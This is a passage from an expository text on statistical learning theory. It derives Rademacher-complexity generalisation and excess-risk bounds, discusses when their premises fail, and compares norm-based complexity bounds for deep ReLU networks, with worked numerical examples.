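R(H) depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner may not know it, but can use the empirical complexity R^(H) instead. Replacing one example changes R^(H) by at most b/n, for the same reason as before, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it too.

There are now two ways to fail. The uniform deviation may be unusually large for this sample, or R^(H) may be unusually small. Allow a failure probability of delta/2 for each:

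Φ ≤ 2R(H) + b · √( log(2/delta) / (2n) )

R(H) ≤ R^(H) + b · √( log(2/delta) / (2n) )

By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − delta. Substituting the second line into the first uses it twice, so three copies of the square root appear. With probability at least 1 − delta, every f in F satisfies

L(f) ≤ L^(f) + 2R^(H) + 3b · √( log(2/delta) / (2n) )

For the thresholds this is 0.016 + 0.041, or about 0.057. The 2 inside the logarithm comes only from splitting delta between two events. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to Φ − 2R^(H), avoids it. The mean of this difference is at most zero, and changing one example changes it by at most 3b/n, so the same bound holds with log(1/delta) and the same factor of 3. This lowers 0.041 to 0.037.

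Computing the empirical complexity is NP-hard for some classes, according to the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*. No fast algorithm is likely to exist for those classes, so an upper bound is usually used instead. Bandeira and colleagues derive such a bound for linear functions of bounded norm and the margin loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ. The true error rate is then at most the average margin loss on the sample, plus 2BX/(γ√n), plus the confidence term. With BX = 1, γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the two added terms are 0.04 and 0.041. If every training example has a margin of at least 0.5, the true error rate is at most about 8%, at 95% confidence.

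### The converse: large complexity means large deviations

An upper bound can be large simply because its proof is wasteful. For Rademacher complexity this can happen only to a limited extent, because the swapping argument also works in reverse. Let H₀ be the centred loss class, which consists of the functions ℓ_f(z) − L(f). Then

R(H₀) ≤ E sup over f of (1/n) · Σσᵢ[ ℓ_f(zᵢ) − ℓ_f(z′ᵢ) ]

= E sup over f of [ L^(f) − L^′(f) ] ≤ 2 · E sup over f of | L^(f) − L(f) |

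The first step replaces L(f) with its ghost-sample version, the second removes the signs by exchanging examples, and the third goes from L^(f) to L^′(f) through L(f). So the expected two-sided deviation is at least half the complexity of the centred class. Mei (2023) treats the upper and lower bounds together in *STAT210B*, a course in theoretical statistics. Bartlett and Mendelson give a similar bound for functions with values in [−1, 1], comparing a function's averages on the two halves of the sample. If the complexity is defined with a factor of 1/n and an absolute value, the expected largest difference over the class is at least the complexity minus 2√(2/n).

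After centring, the complexity R(H₀) is smaller than R(H) by at most about 0.4b/√n. The difference is this large when each function in F has a constant loss and the constants range from 0 to b. Training and true error then always agree, so R(H₀) is zero, but R(H) is about 0.4b/√n. Because the difference shrinks to zero as n grows, uniform convergence fails if R(H) stays well above zero however large n becomes.

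The absolute value matters more, because it also counts harmless deviations, where the training error exceeds the risk. In a reversed version of the memorising example, F contains, for every finite set, a classifier that is wrong on that set and right everywhere else. R(H) is again 1/2, but every function has a risk of 0, so the training error never underestimates the risk. Even when the large deviations are in the harmful direction, the converse guarantees only that some function in the class has a large gap. Training may return a different function, which is the main point of dispute when people apply these bounds to deep learning.

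### What goes wrong without each premise

Both halves of the proof require independent examples, the first to exchange them and the second to reveal them one by one. Suppose a faulty program stores 10,000 copies of one example, the two labels are equally common in the population, and F contains only the two constant classifiers. One of these classifiers has no training errors but a risk of 0.5. The computable bound would wrongly put its risk below 0.05 on every such sample.

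Data collected over time, such as successive video frames, have a milder form of the same problem. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) extended Rademacher bounds to stationary β-mixing sequences. Stationary means the distribution doesn't change over time, and β-mixing means a coefficient β(*a*), which measures the dependence between events *a* steps apart, tends to zero as *a* grows. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) describes the method as thinning. The method cuts the sample into 2μ blocks of *a* consecutive examples, so that 2μ*a* = n, and the proof treats every other block as if it were independent of the rest. This is valid only if delta is larger than 2(μ − 1)β(*a*).

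With n = 10,000 and blocks of 50, there are 100 usable blocks, so μ = 100 replaces n in the confidence term, which rises from 0.012 to at least 0.12. At delta = 0.05, the mixing coefficient β(50) must also be below about 0.00025. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) notes that the blocked complexity can be calculated from data but the mixing coefficients cannot, so the user has to assume that β(50) is small enough. It also reviews extensions to series whose distribution drifts, where the bound needs a further penalty for the drift. Dobrushin's condition is an alternative to mixing that limits the total influence of all the other examples on any one of them. Where it holds, the 2019 paper's result needs considerably fewer examples than thinning does.

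Symmetrisation works for any loss with a finite mean, but McDiarmid's inequality needs the loss to be bounded by some b. For example, a function whose loss is 1,000,000 on one input in a million and 0 on all others has risk 1. About 99% of samples of 10,000 contain no such input, and on those its empirical risk is 0. The theorem still holds with b = 1,000,000, but the confidence term is about 12,000.

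One way to handle an unbounded loss is to cap it and bound the part above the cap separately. Another is to assume that large losses are rare enough. *A Theory on Flow Matching with Neural Networks* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to turn random noise into images or other data by moving it along a path. The squared error in this task is unbounded. The paper proves a generalisation bound for it by assuming that the data are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Its later guarantee about the quality of the generated samples, however, assumes bounded data.

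The theorem requires the class F to be fixed before the training sample is drawn. Otherwise, F could be chosen after training to contain only the trained network. A class with one function has complexity 0, so the theorem would limit the gap to 0.012 in the running example, but the memorising classifier has a gap of 1. The proof fails for such a class because exchanging a training example with a ghost example would change the class itself, and the two orders would no longer be equivalent.

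It is easy to make the same mistake less obviously by setting the weight limit B, the margin γ or the architecture after looking at the training results. These are all part of the class or the loss, so choosing them then breaks the premise. A union bound over a list of candidate classes repairs the problem. The training procedure itself may use the sample in any way, provided that the result lies in F.

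A probability bound on a supremum makes sense only if the relevant events are measurable, meaning that they have probabilities. This always holds for countable classes but can fail for uncountable ones, and the theorem can then be false. Pestov (2011) recalls an example by Dudley and Durst of a class with VC dimension 1 for which uniform convergence fails. Their example assumes the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

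Under that hypothesis, one can reorder the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let the inputs be uniform on that interval, let the true label always be +1, and let F contain, for each number a, the classifier that answers +1 on the predecessors of a and −1 elsewhere. Each classifier is right only on a countable set, so its risk is 1. But any finite sample lies among the predecessors of some a, and the classifier for that a makes no errors on the sample, so Φ = 1 on every sample. The classifiers are thresholds in the new order, so their complexity is 0.016 for 10,000 points, and the theorem would allow a deviation of at most 0.028.

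The proof fails at the exchange with the ghost sample. With n = 1, averaging over the ghost example first gives probability 0 for the event that the ghost example precedes the training example, while averaging over the training example first gives probability 1. Such an event has no defined probability, so exchanging the two examples is not allowed.

Nobody trains such a class, but we still need to know which ordinary classes avoid this problem. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, worked through the proofs that finite VC dimension makes a class learnable and listed the measurability assumptions that textbooks often leave unstated. Their sufficient conditions cover binary classification networks with the common activation functions, including the sigmoid and ReLU, max(0, t).

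Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, shows that the proof works under a weaker condition than some of these. The event in the ghost-sample step only has to differ from a Borel set (one built from intervals by countably many operations) by a set of probability zero, and the supremum need not be Borel measurable. For classifiers with real-valued parameters, this condition holds whenever the output is a jointly measurable function of the parameters and the input, and the true labelling is measurable. Gupta also gives a class that satisfies the weaker condition but not the stronger one. It contains the zero function and the indicators of single points a, where a ranges over a set that is not Borel but has a well-defined probability under every distribution.

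### A machine-checked proof

Sonoda and colleagues had to settle such questions explicitly, because a Lean proof must state all its assumptions. Earlier computer-checked generalisation bounds, such as one by Bagnall and Stewart in 2019, covered finite classes. The new proof, published at the ITP conference in 2026, covers symmetrisation, the bounded effect of one example, McDiarmid's inequality and the resulting two-sided theorem, which uses the expected complexity. The theorem assumes only that losses lie between −b and b, so one example can move the deviation by 2b/n and the confidence term is twice as large as the one above.

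The theorem was proved first for countable classes and then extended to classes indexed by a separable space, one with a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The weights of a network form such a space, since fractions can approximate any real weights. If the loss on each example is a continuous function of the index, the supremum over the countable subset equals the supremum over the whole class.

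The risk L(f) must also be continuous in the index. The formal proof shows this separately, using the uniform bound on the losses and first countability, a condition on the index space that makes it enough to check limits along sequences. Most applications satisfy these conditions, although Sonoda and colleagues could not find them stated together in the standard texts.

A ReLU network with a bounded continuous loss meets the conditions. The zero-one loss fails them because it jumps when a small change in the weights flips a prediction. For classification error, one can apply the checked theorem to the margin loss instead. The next step would use the contraction rule to get from the margin loss back to the network class, but that rule was still future work for the Lean project.

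## From the uniform bound to the error of the empirical minimiser

The uniform bound limits the generalisation gap of f^. Bounding the excess risk of f^ over g, the best function in the class, takes one further step.

### Splitting the excess risk

The decomposition used for finite classes holds for infinite ones too:

L(f^) − L(g) = [L(f^) − L^(f^)] + [L^(f^) − L^(g)] + [L^(g) − L(g)]

As before, the middle bracket is never positive, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the bracket on the right. We don't know which function g is, but it does not depend on the sample, as *Infinite Hypothesis Classes* (Dekel and Huang, 2011) points out.

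That leaves L(f^) − L^(f^), which is at most the uniform deviation Φ. Allow a failure probability of delta/2 for each of the two events:

L(f^) − L^(f^) ≤ 2R(H) + b · √( log(2/delta) / (2n) )

L^(g) − L(g) ≤ b · √( log(2/delta) / (2n) )

By the union bound, both inequalities hold with probability at least 1 − delta. The two square roots are equal, and their sum simplifies. With probability at least 1 − delta,

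L(f^) ≤ L(g) + 2R(H) + b · √( 2·log(2/delta) / n )

The complexity term is the same as in the bound on the generalisation gap. Comparing f^ with g requires only one more application of Hoeffding's inequality.

The running example has a 1-Lipschitz loss with values in [0, 1] and a network class with R(F) = 10/√n, a typical form when the weights have bounded size. By contraction, R(H) is also at most 10/√n. At delta = 0.05 the confidence term is √(2·log 40)/√n, or about 2.7/√n, so the excess risk is at most about 22.7/√n. This bound falls below 0.1 once n reaches about 51,600. With fewer than 516 examples it exceeds 1, so it is vacuous.

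L(g) is unknown, but the same two inequalities also bound it from below. Suppose n = 51,600 and the smallest training loss in the class is 0.30. Then L^(g) is at least 0.30. Since L(g) is at most 0.006 smaller than L^(g), no function in the class has a risk below 0.294. The risk of f^ is at most 0.30 + 0.088 + 0.006 = 0.394. If 0.294 is too high for the application, more data won't help, and the class has to change.

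### Other versions of the theorem

Many papers take a shorter route that gives a weaker result. They start from the two-sided uniform bound, which limits |L(f) − L^(f)| for every f in F, and use it once for f^ and once for g:

L(f^) ≤ L(g) + 4R(H) + b · √( 2·log(2/delta) / n )

The confidence term is the same, but the complexity term is doubled, because the argument treats g as if it too could depend on the sample. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) state their guarantee in this form in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*. The factor of 2 hardly matters there because they study how the error grows with the size of the network.

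The two-sided bound is sometimes necessary. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2022) compares the empirical minimiser with the best function under every rule in a possibly infinite set of rules for combining several losses. Each rule can have a different best function, so a single application of Hoeffding's inequality would not cover all of these functions.

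The theorem can be improved slightly, with log(1/delta) in place of log(2/delta), by applying McDiarmid's inequality once to the sum Φ + L^(g) − L(g). This sum is an upper bound on the excess risk. Its mean is at most 2R(H), since L^(g) − L(g) has mean zero, and changing one example changes the sum by at most 2b/n.

For the average over training samples, no confidence term is necessary. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, begins with the mean of Φ and passes from there to the mean risk of f^, which is at most L(g) + 2R(H). And if some function in the class has a risk of zero, its training loss is zero too, and so is that of f^. Li and colleagues note that only the one-sided uniform bound then matters. (Much faster rates are sometimes possible in that case.)

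| Version | Excess risk at most | Examples for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided uniform bound, used twice | 42.7/√n | 182,500 |
| Uniform bound for f^, Hoeffding for g | 22.7/√n | 51,600 |
| McDiarmid applied once to the sum | 22.4/√n | 50,400 |
| Some function in the class has zero risk | 21.2/√n | 45,000 |
| Average over samples only | 20/√n | 40,000 |

For some important classes, replacing the gap of f^ with the largest gap in the class loosens the bound by only a constant factor in the worst case. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) recall in *Deep learning* that, for a class of classifiers with VC dimension v, every method that returns a function from the class has an excess risk of at least a constant times √(v/n) under some distribution, which is also the order of the upper bound.

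Li and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of s units, of which at most k are active on any one input. For one particular bounded loss, with outputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and biases of a suitable size, no learning method can guarantee an excess risk below the order of √(s/(kn)). ERM achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The proof constructs about s/k separate regions of inputs, each with its own group of k units. In each region, one of the labels +1 and −1 is slightly more likely than the other. About nk/s examples fall in each region, which is too few to detect a difference in probability much smaller than √(s/(kn)), so any method will misjudge which label is more likely in many regions. Real data may be far easier, and the theorem doesn't cover the case where some network in the class is perfect.

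### When training stops above the minimum

A class may have no empirical minimiser. Suppose the loss is 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))) and the network's weights have no size limit. If the network gives the right sign on every training example, doubling its output weights lowers all n losses. The training loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it. With bounded weights, a minimiser usually exists, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum.

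F may also contain no best function g. In that case, the theorem holds with L(g) replaced by the infimum of the risk over F, because we can use any function whose risk is within η of the infimum as the comparison and then let η shrink to zero.

In practice, training stops before it reaches a minimum even where one exists. Let f~ be the function that training returns, and suppose that its empirical risk is within ε of the smallest in the class. The middle bracket, now L^(f~) − L^(g), is at most ε instead of at most zero, and nothing else changes:

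L(f~) ≤ L(g) + ε + 2R(H) + b · √( 2·log(2/delta) / n )

The uniform bound applies directly to f~ as long as f~ lies in F. The argument therefore doesn't need to compare the true risks of f~ and f^, which may differ even when their training losses are nearly equal.

In the running example, if training stops within 0.01 of the minimum, the number of examples needed for a total of 0.1 rises from 51,600 to about 63,700. If it stops within 0.001, the increase is only to about 52,650.

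### How small is ε for gradient descent?

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. The theorem does not bound how far the resulting training loss is from its minimum.

If the loss is never negative, the training loss is an upper bound on ε. The minimum training loss over any class is at least zero, so a network that finishes training with a loss of 0.01 is within 0.01 of the minimum over every class that contains it. This argument requires no theory of gradient descent. But if training finishes at 0.30, perhaps because the labels are noisy, the network may be at the minimum or far above it, and we can't determine which from the training loss alone.

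Finding the empirical minimiser may be impractical. According to Bartlett and colleagues, several natural versions of ERM for neural networks are NP-hard, even with convex losses, and even when some network in the class fits the data perfectly. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) describes its training problem as non-convex and usually infeasible to solve exactly.

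Such worst cases are a poor guide to everyday training, where gradient methods often reach a training loss near zero on networks with many more weights than examples. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that the surplus of weights makes the problem tractable. They also describe these networks as "outside the realm of uniform convergence". On this view, ε is small partly because the class is large, and 2R(H) may be useless for the same reason. A small ε helps only if R(H) is also small for the same class.

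*Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) shows both effects in a bound for boosting, which builds a predictor by adding up simple ones with weights α₁, …, α_T. The bound on the excess training loss falls exponentially with the sum of the squared weights. The complexity term grows in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values once that sum exceeds 1. More rounds of training therefore lower the bound on the excess training loss but raise the complexity term.

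The complexity 10/√n is for a class of networks with bounded weights, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't enforce that bound. Training may therefore produce a network outside the class, and the theorem for the class doesn't cover that network.

Projection solves this by moving the weights back into the class after any step that takes them outside it. Nießen and Müller (2025) analyse a case where the same class serves for both halves of the argument in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Projected Gradient Descent for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. They train a network with one hidden layer of m units to solve the Poisson equation, using a training loss that measures how badly the network violates the equation at sampled points. Whenever a step takes a hidden unit's weight vector more than p/√m from its starting value, the algorithm pulls it back to that distance.

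With high probability over the random starting weights, the average training loss over T steps is at most

C₁/√T + C₂/√m + C₃ · (approximation error for radius p)

up to a logarithmic factor in the middle term. The smallest conceivable loss is zero, so this also bounds the average ε. The complexity bound uses the same set of allowed weights, and that set depends only on the random start and not on the sample.

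The result applies only when the algorithm trains just the hidden weights and the activation function is smooth (which excludes ReLU), and its constants grow with p. A larger radius may lower the approximation error but requires more steps and more units. Nießen and Müller tried the method on a disc with networks of 4 to 30 units, using as many steps as units. The 90th percentile of the average loss fell roughly like 1/√T, matching the theorem's rate. These networks are tiny, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about large ones.

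We can also weaken the assumption about gradient descent. F must still contain f~, but the comparison function can be any function u fixed in advance, not just the best in F, as long as the training loss of f~ is at most ε above that of u. The theorem then holds with L(u) in place of L(g). We can therefore make F large enough to contain everything that training might return, and compare the result only with simpler functions that gradient descent provably matches. However, a larger F makes R(H) larger.

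### When the best function in the class is poor

In the running example, 51,600 examples bring the risk of f^ within 0.1 of L(g), whether L(g) is 0.02 or 0.45. To compare f^ with h, the best predictor of any kind, we add the approximation error L(g) − L(h), which we can reduce only by changing the class, not by increasing n.

Larger networks can approximate more functions. Bandeira and colleagues present the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as we like. The theorem doesn't give the number of units needed. For functions that are smooth in a sense defined by Andrew Barron, N units achieve a root-mean-square error of order 1/√N. For more general smoothness classes, the network size needed grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates.

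A limit on the weights counteracts this. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) considers networks in which the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices is at most K. The upper bound on the complexity of this class is proportional to K. For ReLU networks, a lower bound is also proportional to K, so this growth is not just an artefact of the proof.

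K also limits how steeply the network's output can change. Suppose the target function rises from 0 to 1 while the input moves by 0.01. With K = 10, the output can change by at most 0.1 over that distance, so the error is at least 0.45 at one end or the other, no matter how many units the network has. Maiale and colleagues cite a simpler example from Huster, Chiang and Chadha, who found in 2018 that ReLU networks under certain weight constraints cannot approximate the absolute value function.

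Maiale and colleagues also use Rademacher complexity to prove lower bounds on the approximation error. Suppose every function in a target class G lies within η of a function in F on a given set of points. Replacing each function in G with its neighbour in F changes the signed average by at most η, so R^(G) ≤ R^(F) + η. If G has complexity 0.5 on 1,000 points and F has complexity 10/√1,000 = 0.32, then some function in G is at least 0.18 away from everything in F. Low complexity therefore keeps the estimation error small but also means that the class can't approximate some functions.

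An invented example shows how the two errors balance. Let the complexity be K/√n, which agrees with the running example at K = 10, and suppose that the approximation error is 1/K. Leaving out the confidence term, the bound on L(f^) − L(h) is

1/K + 2K/√n

For 10,000 examples, the sum is smallest at K ≈ 7, where it equals 0.28. For a million examples, it is smallest at K ≈ 22, where it equals 0.089. A hundred times as much data reduces the sum by a factor of about 3 rather than 10, because the best class grows with the sample size.

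The number of units does not appear in this calculation. If the complexity bound depends only on the size of the weights, we can add units to lower the approximation error without raising the bound, as long as K stays fixed. Raising K raises the bound, but the actual risk of the trained network need not rise.

Choosing K = 7 in advance required knowing the approximation error, which is unknown in practice, and choosing K after training violates the assumption that the class is fixed beforehand. Bartlett and colleagues show that adding a suitable complexity penalty to the training loss selects a class whose bound is as good as the best one available, if the uniform bounds hold for all candidate classes at once.

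## Complexity bounds for neural network classes

The running example assumed that a class of networks has complexity R(F) = 10/√n. This bound holds for networks with one hidden layer and a particular limit on the size of their weights, and it follows from the rules for convex hulls, contraction and linear functions. For deeper networks, the bound depends heavily on how one measures the size of the weights.

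### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and a single output computes

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + v_m·ReLU(w_m·x)

Unit j has a vector w_j of input weights and one output weight v_j. (An extra input coordinate that always equals 1 takes care of bias terms.) For any positive number t, ReLU(t·a) = t·ReLU(a), so we can pull the length of w_j out of the ReLU. If u_j is w_j rescaled to length 1, then

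f(x) = v₁|w₁|·ReLU(u₁·x) + … + v_m|w_m|·ReLU(u_m·x)

The path norm of the network is |v₁||w₁| + … + |v_m||w_m|. Let F contain the networks with path norm at most B. For any signs,

Σσᵢf(xᵢ) = Σ over j of v_j|w_j| · [Σσᵢ·ReLU(u_j·xᵢ)] ≤ B · sup over u of |Σσᵢ·ReLU(u·xᵢ)|

where u ranges over all vectors of length at most 1. The absolute value is necessary because output weights can be negative, and removing it costs a factor of 2. The supremum of the absolute value is at most the supremum of the sum plus the supremum of its negative. (Neither is below zero, since u = 0 is allowed.) By symmetry, the two have the same average. Contraction then removes the ReLU, and what remains is the linear class with weight vectors of length at most 1. Therefore

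R^(F) ≤ (2B/n) · √( |x₁|² + … + |xₙ|² ) ≤ 2BX/√n

With B = 5 and X = 1, this is 10/√n. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) uses the same rescaling to motivate the path norm as a complexity measure.

The bound does not depend on the number of units, because every network in F is a weighted average of the functions B·ReLU(u·x), their negatives and zero, and taking weighted averages does not increase Rademacher complexity. The constant factor of 2 is also reasonable. If all n inputs are the same vector of length X, the complexity is about 0.8·BX/√n, so no proof could lower the factor below about 0.8.

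Width can still come back through B. Theoretical work often gives every output weight the size 1/√m. If the input weight vectors have length 1, the path norm is then √m. For 10,000 units that makes B = 100, and the bound 200/√n stays above 1 until n reaches 40,000. (Lei and Xie's main result replaces the length of w_j with the distance it has moved from its starting value.)

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, also limits the path norm. Since |v_j||w_j| is at most (v_j² + |w_j|²)/2, the path norm is at most half the sum of squares. Doubling w_j and halving v_j changes the sum of squares but not the path norm or the function.

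Activations such as tanh don't allow the rescaling step. The rest of the argument works for any 1-Lipschitz activation that is 0 at 0, but it needs separate limits on the input and output weights. If every w_j has length at most A and the |v_j| add up to at most V, the complexity is at most 2AVX/√n. The product AV is never smaller than the path norm, and it is much larger when the units with long input vectors have small output weights.

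### Several outputs

A network that sorts inputs into q categories has q outputs, and its loss depends on all of them. Bartlett and Mendelson dealt with this through Gaussian complexity and Slepian's lemma. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, found a more direct rule. If the loss is G-Lipschitz with respect to the Euclidean distance between output vectors, then

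R^(loss class) ≤ √2·G · (1/n) · E sup over f of Σᵢ Σₖ σᵢₖ·fₖ(xᵢ)

with a separate random sign for each example i and each output k.

The proof removes the loss functions one at a time, as in the contraction rule for one output. With q outputs, however, |f(x₁) − f′(x₁)| is the length of a vector, and exchanging f and f′ no longer removes the bars. But any vector a satisfies

|a| ≤ √2 · E|σ₁a₁ + … + σ_q·a_q|

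which is Khintchine's inequality, with equality for a = (1, 1). The right-hand side is an average of absolute values of ordinary numbers, so the exchange works again for each choice of signs. Maurer also considered a simpler rule, with one sign per example and the length of the vector Σσᵢf(xᵢ) on the right, and showed that it is false for every choice of constant.

The price of having many outputs depends on what the size limit covers. Take q = 1,000 categories.

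- If the class chooses each output independently, the complexities of the outputs add up. The factor is √2·1,000, or about 1,400 times the complexity of one output.
- For linear functions x → Wx, suppose the Frobenius norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most B. Maurer's calculation then gives √q·BX/√n, and with the √2 the factor is 45.
- For one hidden layer, let B limit the path norm summed over all outputs. The earlier argument now leads to the largest of q suprema instead of a single one. Each varies little around its mean, so the complexity is at most (2 + √(2·log q))·BX/√n. With the √2, that is about 8·BX/√n.

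The first case often allows a better bound. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) considers losses that are Lipschitz with respect to the largest change in any single output. The usual margin for several categories, the score of the right category minus the best other score, has this property with constant 2. For such losses, the complexity of the loss class is at most about √q times the largest complexity of any one output, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 categories, this factor is about 32 instead of 1,400.

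### Peeling off one layer at a time

A network of depth D with one output computes

f(x) = W_D·ReLU(W_{D−1}·ReLU( … ReLU(W₁x) … ))

Let B₁, …, B_D be limits on the Frobenius norms of the D weight matrices, and let B be their product. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) bounded the Rademacher complexity of networks within these limits by peeling, which reduces the problem from depth D to D − 1, then to D − 2, and so on.

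The last matrix is a single row of length at most B_D. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the signed sum of the outputs is at most B_D times the length of the signed sum of the last hidden layer. Let h(x) be the vector that enters that hidden layer, and let w_j = |w_j|·u_j be the weights of its unit j. The squared length of the hidden layer's signed sum is

Σ over j of |w_j|² · [Σσᵢ·ReLU(u_j·h(xᵢ))]²

The limit applies to the sum of the |w_j|², so the largest value comes from spending the whole allowance on the one unit with the largest bracket. A million units can do no better than one. Contraction then removes the ReLU. There is an absolute value around the sum, so this costs a factor of 2:

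E sup |Σσᵢ·ReLU(W_{D−1}·h(xᵢ))| ≤ 2·B_{D−1} · E sup |Σσᵢh(xᵢ)|

The same step applies to every hidden layer below. After D − 1 steps only the inputs are left, and

R^(F) ≤ 2^(D−1) · BX/√n

For D = 2 this agrees with the bound for one hidden layer. Even if every matrix has norm 1, the extra factor is 512 for ten layers and about 6·10^14 for fifty.

The choice of norm affects whether a bound can hold at any width. Suppose we limit only the length of each unit's weight vector, instead of the Frobenius norm. Neyshabur and colleagues make m copies of a unit and average them in the next layer with weights 1/m. The function stays the same, but the averaging unit's weight vector has length 1/√m, so the product of the limits falls by a factor of √m. With enough units, a network with at least two hidden layers can then fit any labels at any limit, however small, so the class has no useful bound. Under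 a Frobenius limit, copying doesn't reduce the product, because m copies of a weight vector have √m times the norm of one.

### From 2^D to the square root of D

The factor of 2 for a single contraction step is unavoidable in general. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to keep these factors from multiplying the bound. As in Massart's lemma, they bound an exponential instead of the sum itself. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

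n·R^(F) ≤ (1/λ) · log E[ sup over f of exp(λ·Σσᵢf(xᵢ)) ]

The peeling now takes place inside the expectation. A positive increasing function g satisfies g(|z|) ≤ g(z) + g(−z), and the two terms again have the same average, so each layer still costs a factor of 2. But the factors are now inside the logarithm:

n·R^(F) ≤ (1/λ) · log( 2^D · E exp(λZ) ) = D·log 2/λ + (1/λ)·log E exp(λZ)

where Z = B·|Σσᵢxᵢ|. The mean of Z is at most BX√n, and changing one sign changes Z by at most 2BX. By the argument in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, the last term is at most BX√n + λB²X²n/2. The best λ is √(2D·log 2)/(BX√n), which gives

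R^(F) ≤ ( 1 + √(2D·log 2) ) · BX/√n

The new factor is 2.7 for two layers, slightly worse than the 2 from simple peeling. It is 3.0 instead of 4 for three layers, 4.7 instead of 512 for ten layers, and 9.3 for fifty layers. The peeling step requires an activation with the rescaling property of ReLU. A network with several outputs needs an extra first step to remove the loss. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023) proves a version of Maurer's rule that holds inside any convex increasing function, including the exponential.

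Golowich and colleagues also bound the complexity when the sum of absolute weights entering each unit is limited. Let B_j be the largest such sum allowed in layer j, let B be the product of the B_j, let X now be the largest absolute value of any input coordinate, and let d be the number of coordinates. The complexity is then at most 2BX·√((D + 1 + log d)/n), and the activation only has to be 1-Lipschitz and 0 at 0.

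### Ten layers of norm 2

Suppose a network has ten layers, each with Frobenius norm at most 2, and inputs of length 1. The product of the norms is at most 2^10 = 1,024, and the bound is 4.7·1,024/√n, or about 4,800/√n, where 4.7 is the depth factor. Reducing the bound to 0.05 requires 9.4 billion examples, and would still require 420 million without the depth factor. If each layer had norm at most 1 instead of 2, about 8,900 examples would be enough.

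A Frobenius norm of 2 is not large, since a 100-by-100 matrix with that norm has typical weights of 0.02, and the identity matrix of that size has norm 10. Golowich and colleagues themselves call it "quite restrictive in practice" to assume that the product of the norms stays bounded as layers are added.

A better proof would not remove the product. Let every layer use only one unit. The first computes B₁·ReLU(u·x) for some u of length 1. ReLU leaves numbers that are already positive unchanged, so the remaining layers just multiply by B₂, B₃ and so on, and the last can also reverse the sign. F therefore contains B·ReLU(u·x) and its negative for every u. Since u·x = ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x), the supremum over these functions is at least half of the supremum over linear functions with norm B. The average length of Σσᵢxᵢ is at least X·√(n/2) if all inputs have length X. Hence, on every such sample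 and for every depth,

R^(F) ≥ BX/(2√2·√n) ≈ 0.35·BX/√n

For ten layers of norm 2 this is 362/√n, and bringing it down to 0.05 takes 52 million examples.

Under weight decay, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms can also grow exponentially with depth if the penalty per layer is fixed. If the squared weights of a network with D layers sum to S, the product can be as large as (S/D)^(D/2). In the example, S is 40 and D is 10, so the maximum is again 1,024. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that limiting only the total size of the weights makes an exponential dependence on depth unavoidable.

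The product B matters less if the network's outputs are also large, because with the margin loss the bound depends on B/γ, where γ is the margin. If the network separates its training examples with a margin of 100, a product of 1,024 gives a ratio of about 10.

### How much of the depth factor is real

For classes with Frobenius-norm limits, the lower bound is 0.35·BX/√n at any depth, while the upper bound has an extra factor of √D. The one-unit networks above give one reason to suspect that the upper bound is loose. Their complexity is the same at every depth, since each additional layer only multiplies its input by a number.

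Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removed most of the gap by also using spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In terms of singular values, which are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, the spectral norm is the largest one and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The two are equal only if the matrix has rank 1, meaning that it maps every input to a multiple of one fixed vector. Let ρ_k be the product of the ratios of spectral to Frobenius limits over the first k layers, with ρ₀ = 1. Sellke's bound is

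R^(F) ≤ 15 · BX/√n · √( ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_{D−1} )

If all the ratios are 1, the sum is D and the factor √D reappears. If each ratio is 1/2, as for matrices with four equal non-zero singular values, the sum is below 2 at any depth.

Sellke applies the Golowich argument in several stages instead of all at once. The output of the first k layers has norm at most X times the product of their spectral norms, so changing one random sign has a much smaller effect than the Frobenius norms alone would allow. The intermediate suprema therefore vary less, and the exponential step adds less to the bound. However, the constants are large. With spectral-to-Frobenius ratios of 1/2, the sharper form of the theorem gives 10·BX/√n, which improves on the Golowich bound only for networks with about 59 or more layers.

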